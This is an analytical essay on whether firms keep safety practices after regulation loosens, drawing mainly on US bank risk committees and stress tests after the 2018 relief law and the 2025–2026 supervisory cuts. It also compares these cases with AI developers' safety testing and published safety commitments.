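# Do corporate safety investments survive when regulatory pressure recedes?

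## Safety spending and the regulatory pressure behind it

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power or management time that a firm spends to reduce harm from its own activities. Banks pay people to prevent lending that could make the bank insolvent. Developers of artificial intelligence pay people to test whether a new model could help someone break into a computer network. Firms would do some of this work voluntarily and do the rest because a government makes them. While regulatory pressure lasts, it is hard to tell how much they would spend without it.

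US banking provides one narrow example of regulatory pressure receding. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, required publicly traded bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board committee that oversees risk. In May 2018, the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised that threshold to $50 billion. The change took effect immediately, according to *Regulatory Relief Bill Enacted* (2018), a guide by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, which also supervises holding companies, may still require a smaller company to have a committee, but it no longer has to, according to *Signing of the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief and Consumer Protection Act*, a summary by the law firm Bracewell.

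In June 2018, a holding company with $30 billion in assets had no legal duty to keep its committee, the committee's charter, the directors paid to sit on it or the staff who prepared its papers. Would it have kept them anyway?

### What the money buys

A bank's risk function is the staff who measure and limit its risks and do not report to the business units taking them. If a lending team wants to lend $200 million for an office tower, the risk staff check how much the bank has already lent against offices and can cap the loan or refuse it. They are free to refuse because the head of lending does not set their pay. The chief risk officer, or CRO, runs the function and usually answers to the chief executive and the board risk committee, which approves the overall limits and questions the CRO about breaches. Dodd-Frank set duties and qualifications for the committee and the CRO at larger companies,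 according to NYU's *"Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act" is Enacted*. The same package included requirements on capital, ready cash and planning for the company's own failure.

The same package includes stress tests, which calculate a bank's losses and remaining capital in a hypothetical severe downturn. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or the deposit insurance fund lose anything. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets weighted by risk, a ratio of 10%. If its losses in a recession exceed its earnings by $4 billion, its capital falls to $6 billion and, if its assets don't change, the ratio falls to 6%. The directors then have to decide whether 6% is enough and, if not, whether to pay smaller dividends or make fewer risky loans.

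Much of the expense of stress testing lies in doing it properly and on time. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, gave a sample calendar in a 2019 rule (Federal Register, 2019). For a 2022 test, a bank would start from its books as of December 31, 2021, receive the scenarios by February 15, report its results to the FDIC by April 5 and publish a summary between mid-June and mid-July. The same rule carried out the 2018 relief law's changes to the tests that banks run on themselves. It raised the asset threshold for mandatory testing from $10 billion to $250 billion, let most of the remaining banks test every two years instead of annually, and cut the number of scenarios from three to two. Some commenters warned that a two-year gap could make banks complacent and leave the results stale. The FDIC replied that, based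 on its experience reviewing the tests, testing every other year was enough under most conditions.

AI developers have rough counterparts to all of this. A safety team tests models for dangerous abilities and works on keeping the models under control. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. It serves the same purpose as a bank's written risk limits. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, covering its capabilities, risks and safety tests. In outside testing, people who do not work for the developer, such as staff at a government institute or a non-profit, examine the model.

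AI developers' safety testing resembles bank stress testing only in part. A stress test produces a ratio that anyone can compare across banks, because the banks use the same scenarios and definitions of capital. Developers largely choose for themselves what to test and how to describe it in a system card. They also began publishing frameworks and system cards before any law required them to, whereas many banks built their stress-testing teams because regulators ordered them to.

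### Rules, examiners, penalties and expectations

Regulatory pressure is the combined force of legal rules, supervision, enforcement and the expectation of future rules. Rules are the binding text, such as the $10 billion threshold for risk committees. Supervision is ongoing examination by officials who can demand changes without going to court or writing a new rule. Enforcement means formal orders and fines. Expectation affects firms earliest, because a bank that thinks Congress will restore a requirement in three years has a reason to keep what it would otherwise have to rebuild.

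Supervision is the least visible of these pressures from outside, and it may account for much of the spending. An examiner who finds a weakness can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that the bank has to address. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, described the work and expense this involves in a rule published in the Federal Register (2026). Banks take several steps that no statute specifically requires. They hire consultants, at $300 to $1,200 an hour for the top firms. They also recruit and train staff, rewrite procedures, have internal auditors check the work and sometimes replace computer systems, while managers and directors spend time approving the work.

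These pressures can move in different directions. In 2018 the risk committee rule stopped applying to mid-sized companies, but the Federal Reserve kept its discretion to ask for a committee. The FDIC completed 5,297 examinations in 2022 and 4,699 in 2024, a fall of 11%, according to PYMNTS's trade-press report *Bank Examiner Shortage Looms Amid Changing Risk Landscape*. Over the surveyed period, the number of "problem institutions" rose by 55% to 68. In 2023, regulators proposed a version of the international capital rules known as the Basel III endgame, which would have significantly raised capital requirements at large banks, according to the lawyer Prior (2026) in *Banking Regulation Themes To Anticipate In 2026*. A large bank in 2024 therefore had reason to prepare for stricter capital rules while examiners were completing fewer examinations across the industry.

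### Four decades of tightening and loosening

The main turns in US bank regulation since 1980 run as follows.

| Date | Event | Direction of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1982 | Congress phases out caps on deposit interest and widens what savings institutions may lend for | Looser, until mass failures of savings institutions bring stricter laws in 1989 and 1991 |
| 1999 | The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act lets one company own a commercial bank, a securities firm and an insurer | Looser |
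| 2008 | Large financial firms fail or need public rescue | Tighter from here on |
| 2010 | The Dodd-Frank Act brings in stress tests, risk committees and other standards that rise with a bank's size | Tighter |
| 2018 | The relief law raises the size thresholds | Looser, mostly for small and mid-sized banks |
| 2023 | Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank fail | Tighter for a time: the FDIC hires, and regulators propose higher capital |
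| 2025–2026 | Regulators cut staff and narrow what examiners may demand | Looser |

Of these changes, the 2018 law is the most useful for studying what firms keep, because it relaxed requirements according to a bank's size. The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)* describes four size bands. Banks with more than $250 billion in assets automatically remained subject to all the stricter standards. For banks with $100 billion to $250 billion, only the stress tests run by the Federal Reserve still applied automatically, though the Fed could add other standards. For those with $50 billion to $100 billion, the only stricter standard left was the requirement to have a risk committee, and banks below $50 billion were released from that too. Researchers can therefore compare banks on either side of a size threshold set by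 Congress.

### The loosening of 2025 and 2026

The recent easing of regulatory pressure has come more from the agencies than from Congress. The agencies have cut the number of examiners and limited what the remaining examiners may ask for.

The FDIC added staff after the bank failures of 2023, but its workforce then shrank from over 6,300 at the start of 2025 to just over 5,000 on January 1, 2026, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026). Of those who left, 593 took the government's deferred resignation offer and 289 took early retirement or a buyout. In the budget memo *Proposed 2026 FDIC Operating Budget*, the agency's chief financial officer, Gentry (2025), proposed cutting authorised posts by 19.9% overall, but posts for examiners of financial risk by only 13.1%, to 1,506. Posts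 for examiners of consumer protection compliance were to fall by 21.1%, to 378. Banks with between $10 billion and $30 billion in assets were to get fewer dedicated examiners and fewer targeted reviews.

The OCC has also been cutting staff. The Treasury Department's *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency*, a budget summary for fiscal 2026, counted 3,610 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2024 and projected 2,571 for fiscal 2026. The department's fiscal 2027 summary put the 2026 figure at 2,767, which is 23% below 2024 but a smaller cut than first planned. Some teams were losing well over two-thirds of their people, sources told Risk.net for *How staff exodus could leave the OCC high and dry*. In June 2026 the agency offered another round of buyouts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Preparing for New Round of Job Cuts as Top Officials Depart* (2026). The Federal Reserve planned to cut its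 Board's supervisory staff from nearly 500 to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to an internal memo that Sagalow (2025) described for S&P Global.

On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the FDIC issued the rule on examiners' findings, which took effect on November 2. The rule binds examiners and places no duties on banks. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) summarises the new standard, which lets an examiner issue a matter requiring attention in two situations. One is an actual violation of a banking law or regulation. The other is a practice that departs from generally accepted standards of prudence and either has already materially harmed the bank's financial condition or could reasonably be expected to do so, or to threaten the deposit insurance fund with a material loss. Anything milder becomes a "supervisory observation". The bank need not act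 on an observation or show it to its board, and examiners are not allowed to track whether the bank acts on it. They also cannot turn an observation into a binding finding merely because the bank has ignored it for several years. They may still consider the underlying facts when they set the bank's rating.

If a bank lets a committee lapse while a regulation requires it, the bank is in violation and the examiner can insist that it restore the committee. Once the regulation is gone, the examiner has to argue that the missing committee could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm, which is difficult to show at a profitable bank. Looser supervision therefore has the most effect where an earlier loosening has already removed the rule.

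During the consultation, some critics argued that weak policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble, and others that banks would improve their financial results at the expense of controls. The agencies answered in the Federal Register that the first claim did not match their supervisory experience and that the rule would encourage banks to focus on the most important risks to their soundness. They attributed the 2023 failures to material weaknesses in the banks' finances and concluded that supervisors should concentrate on material financial risks. Both sides have a point. A bank that stops paying consultants to reformat its policy manuals has cut a compliance cost without obviously becoming less safe, so lower spending does not necessarily mean less safety. The OCC expects the rule to save banks more than $100 million. A regulation legally counts as "major" when its yearly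 economic effect reaches that amount, so the figure is probably a minimum the agency was confident of, and the true total could be far higher. The OCC also conceded that narrower findings could delay the discovery of problems and, in extreme cases, end in a bank's failure, though it thought this unlikely.

The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). In October 2026 it went further, reorganising supervision into five regions and announcing plans to raise the size at which tougher standards begin (Berry, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, 2026).

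Enforcement has not simply declined along with supervision. Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, told a House committee on December 1, 2026 that the agency's changes for community banks had freed an estimated $64 billion in capital. In the same testimony, summarised in Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Touts $64 Billion in Freed Capital, GENIUS Act Rule* (2026), he warned banks about failures in money-laundering controls and pointed to the largest civil money penalty in the OCC's history, which the agency had just issued. One record fine is weak evidence about enforcement in general, and Prior had expected less enforcement overall, but the fine gives banks a reason to keep their anti-money-laundering staff while they cut elsewhere.

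Expectations of future regulation are harder to judge. *Democrats preview tough oversight of CFPB post midterms* (Williams, 2026) reported that Russell Vought, the head of the consumer protection bureau, defended deep cuts to the agency before Congress in July 2026, while Democrats signalled tougher oversight after the November elections. In Sagalow's article, Cliff Stanford, a partner at the law firm Alston & Bird, reminded banks that the laws still apply, that the time limits for bringing cases are long and that "the pendulum can swing back and forth".

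How fast regulatory pressure could return depends on what has to be rebuilt. The Federal Reserve can withdraw guidance quickly. The OCC and FDIC rule took ten months from proposal to adoption, and undoing it would probably take about as long. Training new examiners would take longer. The FDIC Office of Inspector General puts it at three years, so recruits who start in 2027 would not be fully trained until 2030. Even a bank that expects strict rules to return soon may reasonably expect few experienced examiners to check on it for some years.

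### Kept, scaled back or dropped

When regulatory pressure falls, a firm can keep a safety practice in substance, scale it back to a cheaper or weaker form, or drop it. The $30 billion holding company keeps its risk committee if the committee has the same remit and the same access to the CRO. The company could scale the committee back by folding its work into the audit committee or halving its meetings, or drop it by dissolving it without reassigning its work. Scaling back is the hardest to see from outside, because an annual report can describe a committee that meets twice a year in the same words as one that meets eight times.

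Whether a safety practice survives also depends on what kind of practice it is. A standing structure is a permanent post, team or committee, such as a chief risk officer or an AI developer's safety team. It has staff, a budget and usually someone senior who would object to closing it. A recurring practice is one that a firm repeats on a schedule or at each product release, like a stress test or a system card, and the firm can do a little less each time. A conditional promise requires little of the firm until a stated event triggers it. For example, a bank may promise to suspend dividends if its capital ratio drops below a set level, or an AI developer may promise to pause training if a model reaches a dangerous capability. Until the trigger comes, outsiders can't easily tell whether the firm still intends to keep its promise.

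## Why a firm keeps or cuts a safety practice when pressure falls

Once Congress had released the $30 billion holding company from its duty to have a risk committee, the company needed some other reason to go on paying for one. A simple rule describes the choice. A firm keeps a safety practice for another year if

V + P + qR > C

The cost, C, is a year's salaries, software, consultants' fees and directors' time. V is the private value of the practice, or what it would earn or save the firm without government involvement. For example, a stress test might lead a bank to refuse loans that would have gone bad, or reassure the investors who lend to it. V excludes the harm that a failing bank does to the deposit insurance fund and to other banks. The bank does not pay for that harm, which is much of the reason for having rules.

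P is the expected penalties avoided. It equals the chance that officials find the practice missing, multiplied by what the finding would cost the firm, including fines and the consultants and rewritten procedures that follow an examiner's criticism. The remaining term, qR, is the expected saving from not having to rebuild the practice. Here q is the chance in any one year that the government requires the practice again, and R is the cost of setting it up again from nothing.

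### An invented example

Suppose a rule requiring banks to run stress tests has gone, along with its penalties. One bank's stress-testing programme costs $2 million a year and is worth $1.2 million a year in better lending decisions. Rebuilding it would cost $6 million. Managers put the yearly chance that the rule returns at 15%, so keeping the programme avoids an expected $0.9 million a year in rebuilding costs. Keeping it therefore nets 1.2 + 0.9 − 2.0, or $0.1 million a year, barely better than dropping it. Keeping it is also slightly better over several years. At 15% a year, the rule returns after a little under seven years on average. By then, a bank that dropped the programme would have saved about $5.3 million but would have to spend $6 million to rebuild it.

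The bank's third option is to run one scenario every second year with a handful of specialists, at a cost of $0.8 million a year. This has a private value of $1.0 million, because the simplest analysis catches most of the bad lending. It also preserves the data systems and expertise, saving $0.8 million a year in expected rebuilding costs. The net value is $1.0 million, ten times that of the full programme, so the bank scales back.

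The result depends on how likely the rule is to return. In the table below, dropping the programme is worth zero, so a negative figure means the firm does better by dropping it. The last column shows the result if the reduced version has a private value of only $0.5 million.

| Yearly chance the rule returns | Full programme ($m a year) | Reduced version ($m a year) | Reduced version with less private value ($m a year) |
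|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| 5% | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.03 |
| 10% | −0.2 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| 15% | +0.1 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| 30% | +1.0 | +1.8 | +1.3 |

If the bank had to choose between the full programme and nothing, it would drop the programme once the chance of the rule returning fell below about 13%. It would keep the reduced version even if the rule were certain never to return, because that version pays for itself. The bank drops everything only when the reduced version is worth less than it costs and the bank thinks the rule is very unlikely to return, which in the last column means a chance below about 6%.

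However likely the rule is to return, that alone would not make the full programme the best choice here, but pressure from examiners could. Suppose examiners still expect the full programme after Congress repeals the rule, and falling short would cost the bank an expected $1 million a year. The full programme then nets $1.1 million, slightly more than the reduced one. Such a bank would keep the full programme after the repeal and reduce it several years later, when supervision eased. Anyone who looked only at the period just after the repeal would wrongly conclude that the bank valued the programme for its own sake.

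Scaling back is the best option in this example because 40% of the spending provides most of the benefit. That is plausible for a stress test but less so for a chief risk officer, since a bank can't easily employ one part-time.

### Why exit lags behind entry

A firm will often keep a practice that it would never have started by choice. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) explains why, using a firm that can enter or leave a market where the price of its product moves unpredictably. Entering has a cost that the firm cannot recover. An idle firm waits until the price exceeds its running costs plus the interest on the entry cost, since the price could fall soon after it enters. An active firm stays at some prices below its running costs, because if it left and the price recovered, it would have to pay to enter again. Between the two trigger prices, a firm remains idle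 or active, whichever it already was. Dixit called this "hysteresis" and found it significant even when sunk costs were small.

The same argument applies to a safety practice if its yearly benefit replaces the price. At 5% interest, the invented bank's $6 million set-up cost comes to $0.3 million a year, so the bank would not start the full programme voluntarily unless its benefits exceeded $2.3 million a year. Once the programme is running, and with a 15% chance that the rule returns, the bank would keep it under the decision rule until the benefits fell below $1.1 million a year. The bank has a reason to continue because it might have to pay the set-up cost again if it stopped, and the money it has already spent should not affect the decision.

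How long the firm expects the loosening to last also matters. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, reports that the gap between the conditions that lead a firm to enter a market and those that lead it to leave tends to widen as sunk costs grow, but that more persistent shocks make even well-established firms more likely to leave. So bankers who say they expect the rules to return have a reason to wait, while those who think the change is permanent have a reason to cut now.

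A temporary rule can also permanently raise a practice's value to the firm. Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, studied workplaces that came under federal affirmative action rules and later left them. In the five years after the rules first applied, the black share of employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points, and it kept growing at a similar pace after the rules stopped applying. Miller attributes this partly to better methods of screening applicants, which the rules had pushed employers to develop. Employers have little reason to drop methods that help them find good workers when the rules no longer apply.

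This effect may be specific to the period studied. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, a Census Bureau working paper that follows Miller's method, found that the same policy had no effect on hiring or employment shares for any minority group between 2000 and 2014, which would leave no effect to persist after the policy stopped applying. Better screening also helps a firm every time it hires, whereas a bank may wait ten years for the recession that makes its stress tests worthwhile. Banks therefore have fewer chances to learn that a practice is worth keeping.

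The people a firm hires to comply with a rule can matter as much to a practice's survival as the methods they bring. Kelly and Dobbin (1998), in *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, describe how active but ambiguous federal enforcement in the 1970s led employers to hire anti-discrimination specialists. The Reagan administration curtailed enforcement in the early 1980s, but by then the specialists supported the programmes from inside the firms, and the programmes survived. A bank's risk staff could similarly defend its safety practices. They know what the bank would lose by closing their department, though they have an interest in exaggerating the loss.

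### Competitors who do not wait

The safety budget doesn't include the business a firm loses to rivals when a safety practice delays its work. If D is the yearly cost of that delay, the firm keeps the practice only if V + P + qR > C + D.

D can easily be the largest figure in the sum. Suppose an AI developer spends $2 million testing a new model, and the tests delay its release by three weeks. If the developer loses $5 million a week in customers who go elsewhere, D is $15 million. While a law makes every developer test for three weeks, D is close to zero because the delay doesn't send customers to rivals. After repeal, each developer has to allow for rivals releasing sooner. Repeal therefore removes the penalty for skipping the tests and also makes testing more expensive, even for a developer that would willingly test if everyone else did.

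Banks felt this pressure before the 2008 crisis. In 2007 Charles Prince, then chief executive of Citigroup, acknowledged problems in the market but said that while the music was playing "you've got to get up and dance". Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, attributes the remark to banks' fear that shareholders would revolt if they fell behind their rivals, and to executive pay that encouraged short-term thinking and risk-taking. In the invented example, an executive whose bonus rises with each year's savings, and who repays nothing when the rule comes back, would ignore the $0.9 million expected saving and drop the full programme.

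Competition can give large firms a reason to favor keeping a rule. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, argues that large banks that have already paid to comply have less reason to lobby for repeal, because the same costs weigh more heavily on small banks and deter newcomers. She quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, who said that burdensome regulation sometimes acted as "a bit of a moat around our business". A large bank has this protection only while the rule also binds its competitors, and continuing the practice voluntarily would not preserve it. The bank could therefore sincerely oppose repeal and still cut the practice afterwards.

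### Promises that cost nothing yet

A firm bears nearly all the cost of a conditional promise at once, when the condition is met. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an AI developer has promised to hold back any model that reaches a certain dangerous capability, much as some developers have promised to pause. Holding the model back would cost $200 million. The promise brings in goodwill from customers, recruits and officials worth $3 million a year, and withdrawing it would cost a one-off $20 million in lost trust.

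If the chance of reaching the trigger in the coming year is 1%, the promise has an expected cost of $2 million and is worth keeping. If the chance is 50%, the expected cost is $100 million, and the developer does better to withdraw the promise and lose $20 million. At about 11.5%, keeping the promise and withdrawing it have the same expected cost, $23 million.

The promise is therefore most at risk shortly before the developer has to act on it. The developer's own researchers may learn from early tests that the triggering event is close, months before outsiders do. Rewriting the promise then does the developer less harm than breaking it later, when outsiders can see both the event and the breach.

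Regulatory pressure affects this calculation by raising the cost of withdrawal. If a law raised that cost from $20 million to $200 million, the developer would keep its promise even if the trigger were certain to occur. When the pressure falls, the promise becomes much easier to abandon, even though its wording has not changed.

### How likely is the rule to return?

The hardest number to estimate is q, because it depends on politics. Coffee (2012) argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* that regulation moves in a regular wave, the "Regulatory Sine Curve". In this theory, which draws on Mancur Olson's work on interest groups, small, well-funded groups with a lot at stake, such as banks, usually out-lobby large, scattered ones, such as investors. A crisis interrupts this pattern. The public is angry, and ambitious politicians find it worthwhile to organise the scattered group and pass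 a law. Then attention moves on, agencies implement the law half-heartedly, enforcement weakens and the legislature eventually cuts back the law. Rules against system-wide risk are especially likely to be weakened, since even investors' usual representatives may side with the banks when stricter rules would mean less lending.

The wave of regulatory tightening and loosening has no fixed length. Coffee says that US securities laws and the separation of commercial from investment banking stayed largely untouched from the 1930s to the 1980s, while Dodd-Frank did so for at most a few years. Both reform and retreat are slower in Europe, which Coffee thinks is because no single party could capture the whole system. The time from loosening to renewed tightening is what matters to a firm that has just gained relief. In the United States, that took about seven years after 1982, eleven after 1999,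 and five after 2018 if the proposals and extra hiring of 2023 count as tightening. Those gaps correspond to a yearly chance of renewed tightening of roughly 14%, 9% and 20%. These estimates come from only three cases, and they fall on both sides of the 13% at which the invented bank would drop its full programme.

In *Regulatory Cycles*, the International Monetary Fund economist Dagher (2018) examined ten financial booms and busts, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to Spain's housing crash. In most of them, governments loosened rules or supervision during the boom and tightened them afterwards, and voters usually voted out the party in power. Staffing at US financial regulators also fits this pattern, jumping around the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s, falling to its mid-1980s level by the height of the housing boom, and rising again after 2008. Sweden in the 1990s fits worst,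 because supervision there did not weaken during the boom.

All ten episodes are in the study because they ended in a crash, so they can't show how often governments loosen rules without a crash following. A firm would need to know that to estimate q. Dagher also acknowledges that the staffing figures are weak. Ireland's spending on supervisory staff, for example, rose throughout its boom while its government openly favoured light-touch regulation.

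One possible explanation Dagher offers, the "sentiment hypothesis", is that voters and honest politicians loosen costly rules in good times because they sincerely believe a crisis has become less likely. A later model by Almasi, Dagher and Prato (2022), in *Regulatory Cycles*, adds elections and shows that competent politicians may loosen rules too much to show off their competence. If sentiment drives the cycle, bank managers presumably share it. As the penalties disappear, they would then also lower their estimates of a stress test's private value and of the chance that the rule returns. Three of the reasons to keep the practice would weaken together, so the cuts would be deeper than a calculation that changed only the penalties would predict.

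Romano disputes that regulation rises and falls in waves. Under what she calls the "iron law", Congress responds to each crisis with new rules and seldom removes them, because repeal has to get past many committees and votes, legislators are short of time, and regulators prefer the status quo. Of 25 important banking statutes passed between 1927 and 2010, she classes ten as responses to crises, and these had more regulatory content than the other fifteen.

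Other critics doubt there is a pattern at all. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examines seven major laws, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the pandemic relief act of 2020, and finds temporary coalitions reacting to unpredictable events, such as close elections and a giant bank merger. In *Financial Crises and Legislation*, Ohlrogge (2022) uses citations to measure the importance of laws and finds a strong link with crises for securities laws but a much weaker one for banking laws. Romano considers the resulting list of statutes unsuitable for testing her theory.

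The wave and the ratchet can be reconciled because Romano counts statutes, while Coffee and Dagher also include enforcement and supervision, which can weaken while the law stays the same. Her data also end before the 2018 relief law, the clearest case of Congress removing rules. Statutes probably accumulate over the decades while enforcement and supervision rise and fall. If so, firms should expect supervision to change direction more often than the law does.

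Romano would make the timing more predictable by giving crisis laws an expiry date, after which they would lapse unless Congress passed them again. Coffee objected that banks would capture the reviews and that agencies fix flawed rules anyway. *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2013) recounts Romano's reply that banks often disagree among themselves and that public reviews would expose capture. She concedes that an expiry date creates uncertainty that could cost firms money, but thinks the several years before a law expires give them enough time to plan. That may be less true of safety investment late in a law's life. A bank would hesitate to spend $6 million setting up a programme two years before the rule behind it might lapse.

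AI developers have even less history to go on. Gould and Van Loo (2025), in the University of Chicago Law Review, compare AI with finance because both need regulation long before the harm appears. But bankers can look back on three centuries of crashes and what governments did after them.

### Predictions for each kind of practice

If the decision rule is roughly right, standing structures should mostly survive looser regulation, at least in name, because they are expensive to rebuild and employ people who will defend them. Banks should save money by cutting the staff who report to the chief risk officer and holding fewer committee meetings. If many banks closed their committees within a year or two of the 2018 law, that would count against this prediction and suggest that they gave little weight to the cost of rebuilding.

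Recurring practices are likely to shrink sooner, because each repetition gives the firm a chance to use fewer scenarios, wait longer before the next round or write a thinner report. The cuts are likely to be deepest where the practice delays a product and competitors no longer delay theirs. If a bank kept testing as often and as thoroughly when no rule or examiner required it, the tests were probably worth more to the bank than outsiders assumed.

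A firm will probably leave a conditional promise alone while the condition that triggers it is far off, then change the promise shortly before the condition is met. The clearest evidence against this would be a developer that met the condition, had no legal duty to stop, and still paused at great expense while its rivals carried on.

If sunk costs matter, firms of the same size should also behave differently when their histories differ. A listed company with $12 billion in assets in early 2018 already had a risk committee and is likely to have kept it. One that grew from $8 billion to $12 billion in 2019 never had to set one up and is unlikely to have done so. If the two are equally likely to have a committee, private value explains the choice and sunk costs matter little.

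## What banks kept after the 2018 repeal of risk rules

The 2018 relief law ended the requirement that listed holding companies with between $10 billion and $50 billion in assets run a yearly stress test and have a board risk committee. If the decision rule is roughly right, most of these companies should have kept the committee and trimmed the tests. Surveys of bank directors and executives in January 2019, 2020 and 2021 allow a first check of this prediction.

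The law freed larger companies from more rules. *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) lists the requirements that stopped applying automatically to companies with $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. These were to run their own stress tests, submit capital plans, report their credit exposures, write a "living will" (a plan for winding the company up if it fails), limit exposure to any single counterparty, have a chief risk officer and meet some rules on ready cash. A conference version of the study, *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk* (2022), explains that the relief came at once for companies below $100 billion but 18 months later for those above. The risk committee remained compulsory above $50 billion, so only companies below that size can show whether a bank keeps one by choice.

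### What bankers said they kept

Bank Director, a US publisher for bank boards and executives, surveys its readers about risk every January. The survey covers banks with up to $50 billion in assets, so all respondents from banks above $10 billion came from the group the law had just released from risk rules.

Bank Director's *2019 Risk Survey* (2019) gathered answers from 180 people eight months after the 2018 repeal passed. Among those from banks above $10 billion, 93% said the board had a separate risk committee, and the other 7% said the whole board handled risk. On stress tests, 60% said their bank was keeping the practices previously required by law, 27% said it had scaled them back, and 13% said it had modified them or was doing so.

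These percentages come from very few people. About 11% of the 180 respondents, or some 20 people, came from banks above $10 billion, and Bank Director did not ask all of them every question. The stress-test percentages are consistent with 9, 4 and 2 people out of 15. The 93% is consistent with either 13 out of 14 or 14 out of 15, so one person reported that their bank had no risk committee. That bank may have closed its committee after the law passed, or may never have had one.

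If 15 people were drawn at random from a very large group, 14 yeses would be compatible with a true share of about 68% to almost 100%, and 9 yeses with 32% to 84%. The real group is small, which reduces the uncertainty. Chronopoulos and colleagues found 71 holding companies of this size with complete accounts, so 15 respondents could represent a fifth of them. But several respondents may have come from the same bank, and people who choose to answer a risk survey may work at banks that take risk seriously.

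The table gives the answers from banks above $10 billion in all three years. The head counts are the smallest numbers that fit the published percentages.

| Survey | Question | Answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Does the board have a separate risk committee? | 93% yes | 13 of 14, or 14 of 15 |
| January 2019 | Has the bank scaled back stress testing? | 60% kept it, 13% modified it, 27% scaled it back | 9, 2 and 4 of 15 |
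| January 2020 | Does the bank run a stress test every year? | 94% yes, 6% less often | 15 and 1 of 16 |
| January 2020 | Has the bank scaled back since May 2018? (yearly testers only) | 67% no, enhanced or modified; 27% no, kept; 7% yes | 10, 4 and 1 of 15 |
| January 2021 | Does the bank run a stress test every year? | 100% yes | 13 of 13 |
| January 2021 | Has it added or deepened scenarios because of the pandemic? | 85% yes | 11 of 13 |

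The risk committees survived for at least the first eight months. Bank Director did not repeat the question in 2020 or 2021, but in 2020, 60% of respondents from banks above $10 billion said the board handled cybersecurity mainly through its risk committee, up from 36% a year earlier. The increase was from 5 of 14 respondents to 9 of 15, and they were different people, so it may be chance. If it is real, some committees took on new work after the rule requiring them was repealed, which would make them harder to close.

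Smaller banks give a rough idea of what boards do without a mandate. Dodd-Frank never required a risk committee at banks with less than $10 billion in assets, yet 59% of respondents from banks with $1 billion to $10 billion had one in 2019. Below $1 billion the share was under 20%, and most boards left risk to the audit committee. The gap between 59% and 93% could come from sunk costs, since the larger banks had already set up their committees. It could equally come from size, because a $30 billion bank has more complicated risks than a $3 billion one. The survey has too few respondents to separate these explanations by comparing banks of the same size with different histories.

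The survey answers about chief risk officers (CROs) suggest that banks above $10 billion find a full-time head of risk worth having even when no rule requires one. The requirement to have a CRO started at $50 billion in assets, so it had not applied to these banks. Yet every respondent from a bank above $10 billion said it had a full-time CRO who met the board at least quarterly. At banks with $1 billion to $10 billion, 51% had a full-time CRO and another 45% gave the job to someone with other duties. Examiners may have encouraged some of these appointments.

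### What "modified" can hide

In Bank Director's *2020 Risk Survey Results* (2020), far more respondents had modified their stress tests (67%) than had scaled them back (7%), although the finding appears under the heading "Scaling Back on Stress Tests". The year before, 60% had planned to keep their practices.

According to the full report, Bank Director's *2020 Risk Survey* (2020), the survey asked whether the bank had "scaled back its approach to stress testing" since May 2018. The 67% chose "No, we have enhanced/modified our bank's stress test practices", but the summary left out the "No" and the word "enhanced". Another 27% said they had kept the old practices, so 14 of the 15 people who answered denied that their bank had scaled back.

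Their denial is also somewhat suspect, because Bank Director asked only people whose bank still ran a test every year. A bank that had moved to testing every third year could not be counted as having cut back. The 2019 survey had no such filter, so part of the fall in "scaled back" answers, from 27% to 7%, may come from the change in who was asked. However, the filter removed only one person from a bank above $10 billion. Counting that person's bank as scaled back would give 2 out of 16, compared with 4 out of 15 in 2019, and a difference of two people means very little.

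The single answer "enhanced/modified" also covers changes that run in opposite directions. Suppose one bank used to run three Federal Reserve scenarios, pay an outside firm to check its models and publish a summary, but now runs one scenario of its own and has stopped paying for the outside check. Suppose another has dropped its published summary but added a scenario in which local office prices halve, which it runs every quarter. Both could truthfully choose "enhanced/modified", although the first has probably become less safe and the second has probably become safer while spending less on paperwork. After the 2019 survey, Emily McCormick, who runs Bank Director's research, acknowledged in *Banks Regain Sovereignty Over Risk Practices* (2019) that respondents had no way to say how their bank was changing its tests, and that it is hard to measure "shades of grey" in a survey.

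The answers show fairly well how often banks tested. The hypothetical bank in the decision rule did best by running a single scenario every second year. In January 2020, only one of 16 respondents from banks above $10 billion reported anything like that. The prediction that recurring practices shrink soon after repeal therefore looks wrong about frequency, at least over the first 20 months. It may still be right about thoroughness, which nobody measured.

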